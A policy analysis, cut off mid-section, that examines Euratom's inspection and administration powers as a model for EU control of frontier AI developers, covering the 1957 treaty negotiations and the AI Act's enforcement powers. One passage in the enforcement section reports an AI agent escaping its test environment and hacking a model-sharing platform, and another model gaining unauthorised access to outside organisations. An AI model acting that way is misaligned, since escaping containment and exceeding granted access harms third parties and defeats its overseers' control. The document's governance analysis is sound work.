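# Euratom's inspection and administration powers as a template for EU control of frontier AI

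## What Euratom's powers are and why they are considered for AI

EU countries jointly promote and supervise civil nuclear energy through the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom. Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands founded it by treaty in March 1957. The treaty requires it to help nuclear industries grow quickly and to ensure that nobody diverts nuclear materials from their intended use. The European Commission sends its own inspectors into nuclear sites and can impose sanctions on operators that break the rules. It can also put a company under outside management for up to four months if the Commission and the state concerned agree on who should take charge.

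A new European treaty could give the Commission powers like those it has under Euratom over frontier AI developers, the companies that train models at or near the current limit of capability. The provisions it would need depend on how Euratom's powers have worked in practice and how closely data centres that house AI chips resemble plants that hold uranium.

### A separate community with shared institutions

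Euratom is legally separate from the EU, but the two share institutions. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the Commission, explains the arrangement in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026). There were three European communities in the late 1950s. The coal and steel community dissolved in 2002, and the economic community grew into the EU. Euratom is the only one left, and it has its own legal personality and a treaty that has hardly changed. It has shared a Commission and a Council of Ministers with the other communities since 1967, and it uses the same court and parliament as the EU. The European Parliament is only consulted on Euratom matters, so it has less influence over them than over ordinary EU business.

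A clause in the Euratom Treaty also gives its rules precedence over the EU's general treaties where the two conflict. Where the Euratom Treaty has no rule of its own, EU law may fill the gap. This is a useful precedent for anyone drafting an AI treaty, because governments put unusually strong powers over one technology into a separate treaty that existing institutions now run, although the precedent also includes the weak parliamentary control.

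Euratom's safeguards are the declarations, accounts and inspections that check whether nuclear material stays in its declared use. Lawyers describe them as supranational, meaning that a common institution exercises the powers directly over people and companies, without a national authority acting for it. A fuel factory in Germany, for example, must report to the Commission under the treaty, and the German government has no right to intervene in that reporting. The Commission's own staff inspect the factory. If the Commission imposes a sanction, the company can appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Commission can also take a state to that court if the state fails to correct an infringement.

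The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna-based body that most people associate with nuclear inspections, works differently from Euratom. It was also founded in 1957, and it carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. But it can inspect only under agreements negotiated with each state or group of states, and it cannot authorise or punish operators. If its board cannot verify that a state has kept nuclear material out of weapons, it can report the matter to its members and the United Nations Security Council. It can also cut off its own assistance and suspend a state's membership rights. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares security agreements, stresses that the IAEA must leave harsher measures to others. No court has authority over the IAEA and its member states. Their agreements provide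 for arbitration panels instead, but nobody has ever brought a case to one.

Mildenstein considers the lack of a court a major weakness of the IAEA system. The treaty texts support her view, though she works for the Commission and might be expected to hold it. Euratom's rules also bind France, the only EU member with nuclear weapons, on its civil nuclear material, whereas France accepts IAEA safeguards only voluntarily.

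Euratom's inspections mainly check whether an operator's books and declarations match what is on the site. They do not routinely look for undeclared activities, for instance by testing the surroundings for traces of radioactivity. Since 1997, the IAEA has had wider access for that purpose in states that accept an additional protocol. This difference matters for AI if the concern is a hidden cluster.

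Inspectors from both bodies visit European plants, and much of their work is tedious. The Joint Research Centre (2026), the Commission's in-house science service, describes thousands of hours of surveillance footage and a new AI tool that cuts the number of events needing manual review by 98%.

### The safeguards chapter in outline

The powers are in Chapter 7 of the treaty. A drafter would look first at the seven articles below, which are condensed from the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016).

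| Article | Subject | Rule in brief |
|---|---|---|
| 77 | Duty to verify | The Commission must satisfy itself that users do not divert nuclear materials from the uses they declared. |
| 78 | Declaration of installations | Anyone who sets up or runs an installation declares its basic technical characteristics to the Commission. |
| 79 | Records | Operators keep and produce records that allow the Commission to account for materials. |
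| 81 | Inspection | Commission inspectors have access at all times to the relevant places, data and people. |
| 82 | Orders to states | The Commission may direct a state to end an infringement by a deadline, and may go straight to the Court if it does not. |
| 83 | Sanctions on operators | A warning, loss of special benefits, administration for up to four months, or withdrawal of materials. |
| 84 | Limits and defence exemption | Safeguards serve only the aims of the chapter and do not extend to materials in defence processing or military stores. |

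Euratom's tightest controls apply to plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium, which the treaty calls special fissile materials. The treaty calls a company or other body that carries out the regulated activity an "undertaking". The most striking sanction in Article 83 is placing an undertaking under administration. The Commission has done this once, in 1990, to a German fuel manufacturer at Lingen.

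### Why large computing sites attract attention

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called model weights. These numbers start out useless, and a training run is the long computation that gradually adjusts them until the model performs well. Training a frontier model requires large numbers of AI accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic such models need, working together in a data centre. "Compute" means this processing capacity, measured in either chips or arithmetic operations.

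Training a frontier AI model requires a building, a stock of scarce chips and a large supply of electricity, but the finished model is a file. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that anyone who gains access to the weights can copy and distribute them free of the physical limits that apply to fissile material. Belfield (2025) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that critics of nuclear comparisons who call AI intangible software are right about the finished model but not about the process that produces it, which needs hugely expensive equipment and energy.

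People who want to slow or stop dangerous AI development tend to focus on the computing site and on the period before the model file exists. The chip supply also helps them. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, recounts the argument of Sastry and colleagues that hardware, unlike data and algorithms, is tangible and comes through a concentrated supply chain. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) is subtitled "Building the Pause Button", and *Article II*, a draft treaty against superintelligence, defines the clusters it would cover by reference to the capacity of just 16 high-end chips.

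Support for a power to stop frontier AI is no longer confined to the industry's critics. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, also want limits on the most capable systems, according to Euronews' *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI* (1 December 2026). A few months earlier, *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by a group of experts convened by Monika Schnitzer of LMU Munich, named loss of control over AI systems among the threats Europe faces. There is a case for inspection even without a power to stop anything. Because the most capable models are often unreleased, Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, urges the EU and Canada to demand visibility together.

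Most of the AI computing that Euratom-style inspectors would want to see is outside the EU. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the EU's share of the world's AI compute at 5%, against about 75% for the United States and 15% for China. A European treaty with inspection rights on European soil would therefore reach only a small part of frontier training at first. The EU's share may rise. On 30 July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven very large AI computing centres, or "gigafactories", backed by up to €10 billion of European and national money (Agence Europe, *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*). Euratom-style inspectors would visit sites of this kind.

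### From the IAEA to Euratom

People who look to nuclear law for lessons about AI institutions mostly study the IAEA. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw such lessons from nuclear history. The IAEA is their most common institutional model, and the review does not mention Euratom. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) covers 49 proposals for new AI bodies and dozens of existing organisations that might serve as models, but Euratom is not among them.

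As of December 2026, no published proposal appears to use Article 83, or Euratom's safeguards more generally, as a model for AI. The nearest ideas are about a European AI regulator. *Guardians of the Digital Frontier* (2025) argues for a supranational EU agency for AI. Pavlidis, in *From the AI Act to a European AI Agency*, asks whether such an agency is still justified now that the EU has the AI Act and an AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

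Euratom may be omitted partly because most of this literature aims for a worldwide agreement that includes the United States and China, while Euratom is a regional arrangement among close allies. The way researchers gather precedents could also contribute. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) draws lessons for an AI treaty from a database of 33 arms control agreements. The database's coverage starts in 1959, two years after the Euratom Treaty was signed.

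On paper, Euratom answers some of the standard objections to an "IAEA for AI". Hatz's list of objections includes the IAEA's trouble with enforcement and the leading role of private actors in AI. Euratom deals with companies directly and can punish them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that formal challenge inspections, which one state must request against another, tend to go unused when the suspected state has a powerful patron. Under Euratom, the Commission can inspect without waiting for a government to make an accusation.

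Other objections apply fully to Euratom. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopic ratios, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI capabilities have no equivalent that can be counted or measured. The same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so inspection protocols would need continuous revision, but Euratom did not replace its main safeguards regulation of 2005 until 2025.

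A Euratom power can therefore serve as a template if it works as its text suggests and does not depend on properties of nuclear material that compute lacks.

Article 83 lets the Commission put a company under an outside administrator, but the Commission and the state with jurisdiction must appoint that administrator jointly. A government that wants to protect a national champion can therefore presumably delay the appointment. An appeal to the Court also suspends the sanction while the case is pending, unless the Court orders immediate enforcement. The text alone is thus a poor guide to how much power the Commission has in practice, which has to be judged from the historical record.

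The test about materials has different results for different articles. Article 79 depends on inspectors being able to weigh uranium, compare the result with the operator's records and ask about any difference. Inspectors can count chips too, but a count does not show what the chips have computed, and a model's weights can be copied without anything going missing from the inventory. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), an AI counterpart of the IAEA regime would have to certify the total compute used in training, the type and size of the model, the completion of safety tests before release, and the declared limits on the model's use. An inspector could in principle measure the compute, but would have to judge whether a safety test was good enough. Hatz attributes to Baker the more hopeful view that verification may become no harder than the nuclear problems that earlier treaties managed,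 if inspectors concentrate on chips and engineers develop the right methods in time.

The sanctions also vary in how easily they would carry over to AI. Withdrawing nuclear materials corresponds to removing chips or access to them, but this would come too late if a model's weights had already been taken off-site. Withdrawing financial assistance would carry over easily to sites that depend on public money, as the planned gigafactories will. Placing a company under administration changes who gives the orders there, which doesn't seem to depend on whether the company handles nuclear materials.

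## Why six governments accepted these powers in 1957

Euratom's six founding states negotiated its treaty between 1955 and 1957, alongside the treaty that created the common market. West Germany had only just regained its sovereignty, and France was secretly preparing to build an atomic bomb. Both governments nevertheless agreed that officials of a common institution could enter their civil nuclear plants and punish the operators. Historians mostly agree about the order of events but disagree about whether the United States or the Europeans were responsible for the strength of the controls.

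### The negotiations, 1955 to 1958

The plan for Euratom came from the circle around Jean Monnet, the French official who headed the European Coal and Steel Community. The French parliament had rejected a treaty for a European army in August 1954, and Monnet wanted a project that could revive European integration without a second defeat. According to *The United States, Euratom and European Integration 1955-1957* (Skogmar, 1999), atomic energy looked suitable to him because people expected so much of it and no vested interests stood in the way. Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, took up the idea, while the Dutch government proposed a customs union for all goods. The six foreign ministers discussed both plans at Messina in Sicily on 1 and 2 June 1955 and set up a committee to study them, which Spaak soon led.

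France cared more about the atomic plan and West Germany more about the common market. Louis Armand, who led the committee's atomic work, proposed an organisation with a monopoly over nuclear materials. The German delegation refused to endorse his report in November 1955. Ludwig Erhard, the economics minister, and much of German industry saw the proposal as French state planning. Franz Josef Strauss, the new minister for atomic affairs, wanted to work with the Americans and the British. He told officials in Washington that without Britain, Euratom would consist of "five blinds and one half-blind", the half-blind being France.

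Monnet responded with a pressure group, the Action Committee for the United States of Europe, made up of party and trade union leaders from the six countries. On 18 January 1956 it called for a community that would own all nuclear fuel, control its use and serve only peaceful purposes. The next day the German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, sent his reluctant ministers written guidelines in favour of integration. *Zwischen Pax Americana und Pakt Atomica* (Segers 2006), which draws on German, French and American archives, quotes his reminder to them that the Americans saw an atomic community with its own powers as decisive. Spaak's committee completed its report in April, and at Venice on 29 and 30 May ministers from the six countries agreed to use it as the basis for negotiating two treaties.

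The talks stalled in October over the common market. On 5 November British and French paratroops landed in Egypt, which had nationalised the Suez Canal Company that summer. The Soviet Union threatened Britain and France, and the United States refused to support them. Adenauer was already on the night train to Paris, and on 6 November he met the French prime minister, Guy Mollet. French ministers seriously expected a missile attack on the city, Segers writes, and Adenauer told them that Western Europe had to unite "contre l'Amérique" (against America).

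The two leaders settled most of their differences. Adenauer accepted the principle of a purchase monopoly and France's freedom to prepare a weapon. Mollet accepted exceptions to the monopoly and promised to work to complete both treaties at the same time. The six governments signed the treaties on 25 March 1957, the French and German parliaments approved them in July, and both entered into force on 1 January 1958.

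Armand, Franz Etzel and Francesco Giordani had meanwhile visited Washington to plan a programme of nuclear power stations. Their report, *A Target for Euratom* (1957), led to a 1958 cooperation agreement under which the United States would help build reactors in Europe and supply the enriched uranium to run them.

### American fuel in exchange for controls

Natural uranium contains only a small share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily. Enrichment raises that share, slightly for many types of reactor and greatly for bombs. Enrichment required enormous plants, and those in the United States used about 12% of the country's electricity in 1956, according to Skogmar. No country in continental Western Europe had such a plant. France had asked Britain for help building one, but Britain refused in February 1955 because the United States objected.

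The United States could therefore set terms. In February 1956 President Eisenhower offered 20,000 kilograms of uranium-235 for civil programmes abroad, and in November his officials published prices as low as those American users paid. Buyers usually had to sign a bilateral agreement that let American inspectors check their use of the material.

In May 1956, days before the Venice conference, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had the six governments informed that Euratom could replace such agreements only if it had effective common authority, and if its authority over fuel was as complete as if it owned the fuel. Skogmar points out that this was the only matter on which the Americans made their cooperation conditional.

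Legal scholars give the most weight to the explanation that the six governments accepted safeguards so that they could import American nuclear material, which had to remain traceable and in civilian use. Mildenstein, citing Södersten's *Euratom at the crossroads* (2014) in an article for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, identifies this as the primary reason they wrote safeguards into the treaty. *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials*, published by CVCE, a Luxembourg research centre on European integration, reports that French officials expected the Americans to refuse all cooperation or impose their own controls if Europe had none. Article 77 of the treaty reflects this bargain by requiring the Commission to enforce any safeguards the Community has promised to a foreign supplier.

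Officials in Washington knew that American leverage was limited. One of them, Livingston Merchant, argued in January 1956 that the Europeans would achieve atomic independence with or without help and that what the United States could offer would lose value over time. Britain was selling reactors too. The Americans also kept up separate talks with France and West Germany, which made each fear that the other would get a deal of its own. According to Skogmar, this pressure worked on the Germans but not on the French, who could see that Washington wanted a supranational Euratom above all.

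### A check on West Germany and an exception for France

The occupying powers had barred West Germany from any significant nuclear work. When they lifted the ban in 1955, the main obstacle to a German bomb was Adenauer's declaration that the country would not manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. Skogmar doubts that this was a solid guarantee, since the promise was unilateral and subject to a legal doctrine that can release a state from a commitment when circumstances change fundamentally.

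Several governments wanted firmer constraints on Germany. A French foreign ministry note of April 1955, quoted by Segers, recommended an association that would prevent Germany from making an atomic effort on its own. According to CVCE, this was France's main motive, along with securing enough cheap material for its own plants. British officials who watched the talks from outside thought that most of the countries involved valued atomic cooperation mainly as a way to control Germany militarily. Dulles had the broader aim of binding West Germany so closely to Western institutions that it would never accept neutrality in exchange for reunification.

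The Germans had reason to agree because they were about ten years behind in nuclear technology, had no uranium of their own and needed a partner. They objected mainly to unequal inspection, and argued that if Euratom's inspectors were to visit German plants, they should visit French military plants as well. According to CVCE, German officials feared that France would use military secrecy as an excuse to avoid the supervision and exchange of data that its partners had to accept. They also suspected that Euratom would let the French see German industrial technology.

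France would not give up its weapons programme. Antoine Pinay, the foreign minister, warned Spaak privately at a meeting in September 1955 that the French parliament would never approve a community that hindered military development. In April 1956 Spaak proposed a compromise under which no member would test a bomb for five years and Euratom would then vote on whether members could make weapons. The wait would have made little difference to France, which needed about five years to prepare a test anyway. In July Mollet assured the French parliament that Euratom would not obstruct the military programme, and parliament endorsed the project by 332 votes to 181.

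Adenauer conceded the point in November, and the final treaty exempts defence activities from inspection. Skogmar calls this an American failure as well as a German concession, because an uninspected sector went against the terms Dulles had set in May. The Americans did not press the matter, since France would probably have rejected the treaty if they had.

### Scarce energy, a young industry and the coal and steel precedent

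Energy cost about twice as much in Western Europe as in the United States, and according to a forecast cited by CVCE, Europe's energy imports would double or even triple within a few years. The Suez crisis then interrupted oil supplies. These pressures explain why governments wanted reactors quickly, but they explain why governments accepted inspectors only to the extent that the quickest route to reactors depended on American fuel.

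Monnet's point about vested interests is only partly convincing. There were few civil plants in 1955, so hardly any owner had an existing business to protect. But German industry fiercely opposed the project to protect the business it hoped to build. It objected mainly to public ownership of fuel and to the purchase monopoly, which threatened its future freedom to trade. France's main nuclear organisation, the state-run Commissariat à l'énergie atomique, was also hostile at first because it feared losing influence. Segers finds that it softened once the Americans had blocked its other routes to an enrichment plant.

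The six had also been subject to a supranational regulator since 1952. The High Authority of the Coal and Steel Community could demand information from companies and fine them, so the idea of a common body giving orders to firms was no longer new. Monnet's Action Committee asked for an atomic community along the same lines, and Dulles described the coal and steel body to Eisenhower as a proven success. The precedent evidently helped the project's supporters to design and defend it. It is harder to tell whether it changed any opponent's mind, and the plan for a European army had failed in 1954 despite it.

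### What the negotiators weakened

The treaty of 1957 was weaker than the plans of 1956 in several respects.

| Issue | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Monnet's committee wanted peaceful uses only. | The treaty contains no ban on military uses. |
| Weapons tests | Spaak proposed a five-year moratorium. | The negotiators dropped it. |
| Reach of inspections | West Germany wanted inspectors in military as well as civil plants. | Defence activities are exempt. |
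| Ownership of fissile material | Monnet's committee wanted Euratom to own nuclear fuel. | Euratom is the formal owner, but lawful holders have unlimited use. |
| Purchases | Armand proposed a monopoly. | Users may buy elsewhere if Euratom cannot supply them or its prices are abusive. |

The right of entry in Article 81 and the sanctions in Article 83 do not appear among these disputes. Skogmar covers the arguments about ownership, supply and the French bomb in detail but does not explain how negotiators arrived at the wording of either article, so any account of their origin involves some guesswork.

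Wide access had a technical justification. According to a document from the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE), someone could divert nuclear material at any stage of its processing, and a later diversion is more dangerous because fewer steps remain before a weapon. Control therefore had to combine strict accounts with on-site inspection at every stage. Once defence sites were exempt, governments had less reason to resist these controls at other sites.

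Governments may have found it tolerable for a company to be placed under administration because they would help choose the administrator. The sanctions also differ oddly from those in the coal and steel treaty. The Commission can place a nuclear company under administration under Article 83, but it cannot fine one.

### American pressure or European aims

Krige (2008), in *The Peaceful Atom as Political Weapon*, gives the United States the leading role. In his account, the State Department used American dominance in nuclear technology to steer French and German resources into a civilian programme under a supranational body. Skogmar instead describes a compromise among three main players, the United States, France and West Germany, in which each failed to get something it wanted.

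The order of events does not fit an explanation based on American influence alone. The French cabinet supported an atomic community on 22 April 1955, and a week later in Bonn, Adenauer and Pinay agreed to pursue nuclear cooperation. Skogmar found no sign that Adenauer had consulted Washington first, and no high-level American effort for the plan until after the Messina conference.

Europeans also asked for some of the pressure that the Americans later applied. In September 1955 the German foreign minister, Heinrich von Brentano, told Dulles that a clear American statement in favour of the community would be very helpful. The following month Carl Friedrich Ophüls, West Germany's ambassador in Brussels, urged the State Department to make clear that German industry would gain nothing from a separate deal. Segers reports that within days the Americans sent a secret note to that effect to ministers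 in Bonn, including Strauss, whom Ophüls wanted to restrain.

By the autumn of 1956 Adenauer had a different reason to move towards France. American newspapers had revealed the Radford Plan, a proposal to cut conventional forces and rely more on nuclear weapons, and Adenauer feared that American troops would leave. On 5 October he told his cabinet that he wanted to use Euratom to obtain, as quickly as possible, the ability to make nuclear weapons. *Between Pax Americana and an Pact Atomica*, the English summary of Segers's article, calls American influence on the West German position indirect but crucial. This evidence suggests that some of that influence came from Germany's loss of trust in the United States.

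Mallard (2010), in *Crafting the Nuclear World Order (1950-1975)*, argues that the treaty's drafters meant to help a united Europe acquire nuclear weapons. He gives three main reasons. First, France, West Germany and Italy made secret agreements on military cooperation in 1957 and 1958. Second, Euratom's ownership of fissile material was nominal unless its inspectors proved an offence. Third, the foreign ministers deliberately chose a "control of conformity", in which inspectors checked only that material was used as declared, so a plant that declared military work would not break the rule. American inspectors, by contrast, had to verify that the use was not military.

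The treaty's text supports the important distinction between the two kinds of control. The secret cooperation is well documented, although Charles de Gaulle ended it after returning to power in 1958. But Mallard's account of the drafters' purpose conflicts with other evidence. In February 1956, Monnet told the American ambassador in Paris that all members should give up nuclear weapons for ever. He may have been telling the Americans what they wanted to hear, and Mallard accuses Monnet's circle of deceiving the US Congress a year later.

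The confidential part of Dulles's instructions to American embassies in May 1956 is harder to dismiss. In it, he wrote that the United States wished to discourage the production of atomic weapons in countries that did not yet make them. Mallard's interpretation therefore fits some French and German ministers better than it fits the treaty's American sponsors, at least in 1956.

American terms best explain why the Community needed real authority over nuclear material. They explain less well why Europeans did the inspecting, because the Americans normally insisted on their own inspectors. In April 1956 Monnet told Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, that Euratom should do its own inspections, and in 1958 the United States agreed. Skogmar describes this as the only time it accepted such an arrangement for its nuclear exports.

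Sterling Cole, the American who first led the IAEA, fought the concession because he expected other regions to demand the same privilege. Kratzer notes in *IAEA Safeguards* that the Americans added language to the agreement anticipating a later role for the IAEA. Dulles asked for common authority and effective safeguards but did not specify how Euratom should punish a company, so the coal and steel precedent is a more likely source for the treaty's sanctions.

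### Decline in the 1960s

The shortages that had made Euratom attractive soon disappeared. Prospectors found new uranium deposits, military demand levelled off and prices fell. In the *Briefing Paper Prepared in the Department of State*, American diplomats attributed the disappointment with Euratom to this complete change in the energy situation. They reported that some people in the member states saw no reason to keep an institution that competed with national atomic bodies for scarce funds, but they did not think political leaders shared this view. They noted that Italy had sent its request for fuel through Euratom.

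Governments put their money into national programmes. France had decided to build an enrichment plant alone when its partners would not pay for a joint one, and under de Gaulle it tried to avoid dependence on the United States. The treaty gave the Commission no legal power to make states coordinate their research. Even where Euratom did have a say, its supporters hesitated to use it. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* of May 1960, one participant in American talks on Euratom feared that Euratom would lose standing with its members if it stopped France from making a separate agreement with Washington that year.

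The joint reactor programme did badly too. Mallard reports that six years after the treaty was signed, Europeans had bought one American power plant under the programme instead of the planned six. CVCE's *The causes of the failure* records that Mario Pedini, an Italian member, warned the European Parliament in September 1964 about the dangers facing the Community. *Rethinking Nuclear Integration*, a paper on the nuclear business in Italy and France, dates the open crisis to 1965 and a period of stagnation to 1967–69. Euratom then concentrated on research such as nuclear fusion and gave up its ambition to run an industrial policy.

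The safeguards kept working throughout and survived a serious challenge during negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept international inspection. The Soviet Union said that nobody could trust Euratom to inspect its own members. In February 1967 the American ambassador to NATO told the Europeans that the United States also wanted the IAEA to take over inspections. The Commission resisted and kept its inspectors, though the IAEA gained a role beside them. Mallard explains this partly by arguing that an institution with rights of control will fight to keep them.

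The sanctions plausibly lasted because the Commission seldom used them. It did not place a company under administration until 1990, so for more than thirty years no operator had suffered from that power and no government had a fresh grievance against it. Several of the rules on ownership and supply fell out of use in the same period but stayed in the treaty, which suggests that governments did not bother to repeal rules that did not trouble them.

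Euratom's inspectors, by contrast, worked throughout these years, and the Commission defended their role against both superpowers. Member states also had a practical reason to keep them, because the alternative was inspection by a worldwide agency in which they had less influence. Skogmar concludes that, until West Germany joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Euratom's lasting purpose was to confirm that the country still had no nuclear weapons. The other members needed that confirmation even after they had lost interest in a common nuclear industry.

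### The conditions that made the grant possible

Some of these conditions were terms of the bargain itself, and the treaty would probably have failed without them:

- The United States controlled a fuel that the six could not yet make, and it offered more of it to a community with strong controls than to any single country.
- France could continue its weapons programme outside the reach of inspectors.
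- West Germany obtained the common market, which it wanted more than Euratom, at the same time.
- Companies kept the use of their nuclear material and could buy elsewhere if Euratom failed to supply them.

Other conditions made agreement easier:

- The neighbours' fears centred on one country, which was behind in the technology and wanted to be a trusted partner again.
- The civil industry had few plants, so companies were defending their plans more than their property.
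- The Coal and Steel Community had accustomed governments to a common body with direct powers over firms.
- Everyone expected energy and uranium to be scarce, and they signed before events proved them wrong.
- The Suez crisis gave French and German leaders a reason to settle quickly.
- Adenauer was strong enough to overrule the ministers and industrialists who opposed the plan.

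## What EU bodies can already do to AI developers and other companies

When the six governments drew up Euratom, no common institution supervised nuclear companies. Someone drafting a similar treaty for AI in December 2026 would start with far more law in place. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission powers over companies that build frontier models, and competition and banking law let EU bodies intervene in companies even more forcefully. A new treaty is justified only for powers that these laws don't provide. For powers modelled on Euratom's, the main questions are whether existing law lets officials enter a company's premises, stop a training run before the model reaches the market, and take over the company's management.

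### The AI Act's powers over models

The AI Act of 2024 has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and a developer can argue that a model above it does not present such risks.

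Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that they will meet it. They plan their computing capacity well in advance, so the notice can arrive while the model is still in training.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have a transition period, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For newer models, the Commission can take four kinds of action.

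The AI Office can demand documents and other information from developers under Article 91 of the AI Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the enforcement system, because the Office cannot judge compliance without reliable information about what a model can do and how the developer trained it.

If the documents are not enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 92, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, mentions access through programming interfaces and to source code. The Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, specifies that evaluators can ask for the model weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the developer's own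 employees have. Evaluators can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what they are testing.

The Commission's third power, under Article 93, is to request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer does not comply, Article 101 allows the Commission to fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Refusing to provide information or blocking an evaluation is a separate offence, as a lawyer points out in Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

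### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has so far used only the mildest of these powers. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal questions, each headed "Simple request for information". *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers.

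The AI Office soon questioned OpenAI and Anthropic more closely. During the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which draws on a Euronews report. By late November, the Commission had asked for more information, including the number of incidents, their effects on the EU and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter urging EU leaders to ensure full enforcement of the rules, from evaluations to market removal and fines.

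On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists that the Commission could withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers this threat new in connection with specific incidents. But no evaluation, recall or fine under these powers had become public by early December. The AI Office also has limited capacity for such work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

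### Entry to premises under the Digital Omnibus

The articles on models contain no right to enter a building. Evaluators work through access that the developer provides. If the developer sells the model in the EU, the Commission can demand access to its weights even when they are stored in a data centre in Texas, which a European official could not enter for a physical visit. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it but cannot gain access by force.

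The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, gave the AI Office a right of entry for some AI systems. The AI Act distinguishes a system, such as a chatbot, from the model it runs on. Under Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose developer also built the underlying model, as well as systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines.

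For these systems, the new Article 75a allows officials to enter the operator's business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The adopted text (Council of the EU, 2026) requires national authorities to help if the company resists, with police if necessary. The officials must get a court's permission where national law requires it. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act* compared the powers in an earlier draft with those in competition law, and the final wording is very close to that of competition law.

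The Omnibus did not extend this right to the articles on models. An inspection of a chatbot could still produce evidence about its model, because the AI Office may use what it collects for any purpose under the Act. But the Office probably could not plan an inspection to gather such evidence. In 2015 the Court of Justice annulled two competition inspections of Deutsche Bahn because the Commission had briefed its inspectors beforehand about a separate suspicion. The courts may well apply the same limit to AI.

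It is also unclear whether inspectors could enter a data centre that a developer only rents. Article 75a covers premises "of the operator concerned", and a cloud company that supplies computing capacity is not necessarily an operator under the Act.

### Training runs and unreleased models

The AI Act mainly regulates the market. It applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). But Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model is on the market. A company that trains a model and uses it only for its own research may therefore fall entirely outside the Act.

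This is why lawyers disagree about the summer's incidents, which happened during testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission maintains the Act applies in full, while legal experts have questioned how far its powers extend. Article 55 supports the Commission's position because it requires developers of systemic-risk models to deal with risks from the "development" of those models as well as from their use. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also treat a model's life as starting with its main training run. On this reading, a developer that intends to sell a model in the EU already has duties while training it. The exclusion in Article 2 supports the narrower reading, as does the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which leaves out models used for research before release.

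Even the broad reading does not clearly empower the Commission to halt training. The measures in Article 93 concern the model's presence on the market, apart from a general reference to reducing risks. The procedural rules of July 2026 come closest to a preventive power, because they allow the Commission in urgent cases to order interim measures on the basis of an apparent infringement, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market".

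The word "including" leaves room for other orders, and the Commission could conceivably try to order a pause in a training run. A developer would have a good argument against such an order, because the Commission wrote this power into an implementing regulation whose legal basis covers only the arrangements for evaluations and the procedure for fines. In competition law, by contrast, the power to order interim measures is in the main regulation, which the Council adopted. A court might decide that a procedural rule cannot create so strong a power, especially if the Commission used it against a model not yet on the market.

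None of these provisions, for models or for systems, lets the Commission replace a developer's managers or run the company.

### Competition inspections

The Commission has inspected companies suspected of cartels and abuses of market power since the 1960s. Under Article 20 of Regulation 1/2003, it orders an inspection by its own decision after consulting the national competition authority. Its officials can arrive unannounced, enter business premises, copy documents, seal rooms and question staff, but they cannot use force themselves. If a company resists, the member state must help. A national judge may check that the proposed force is not arbitrary or excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary.

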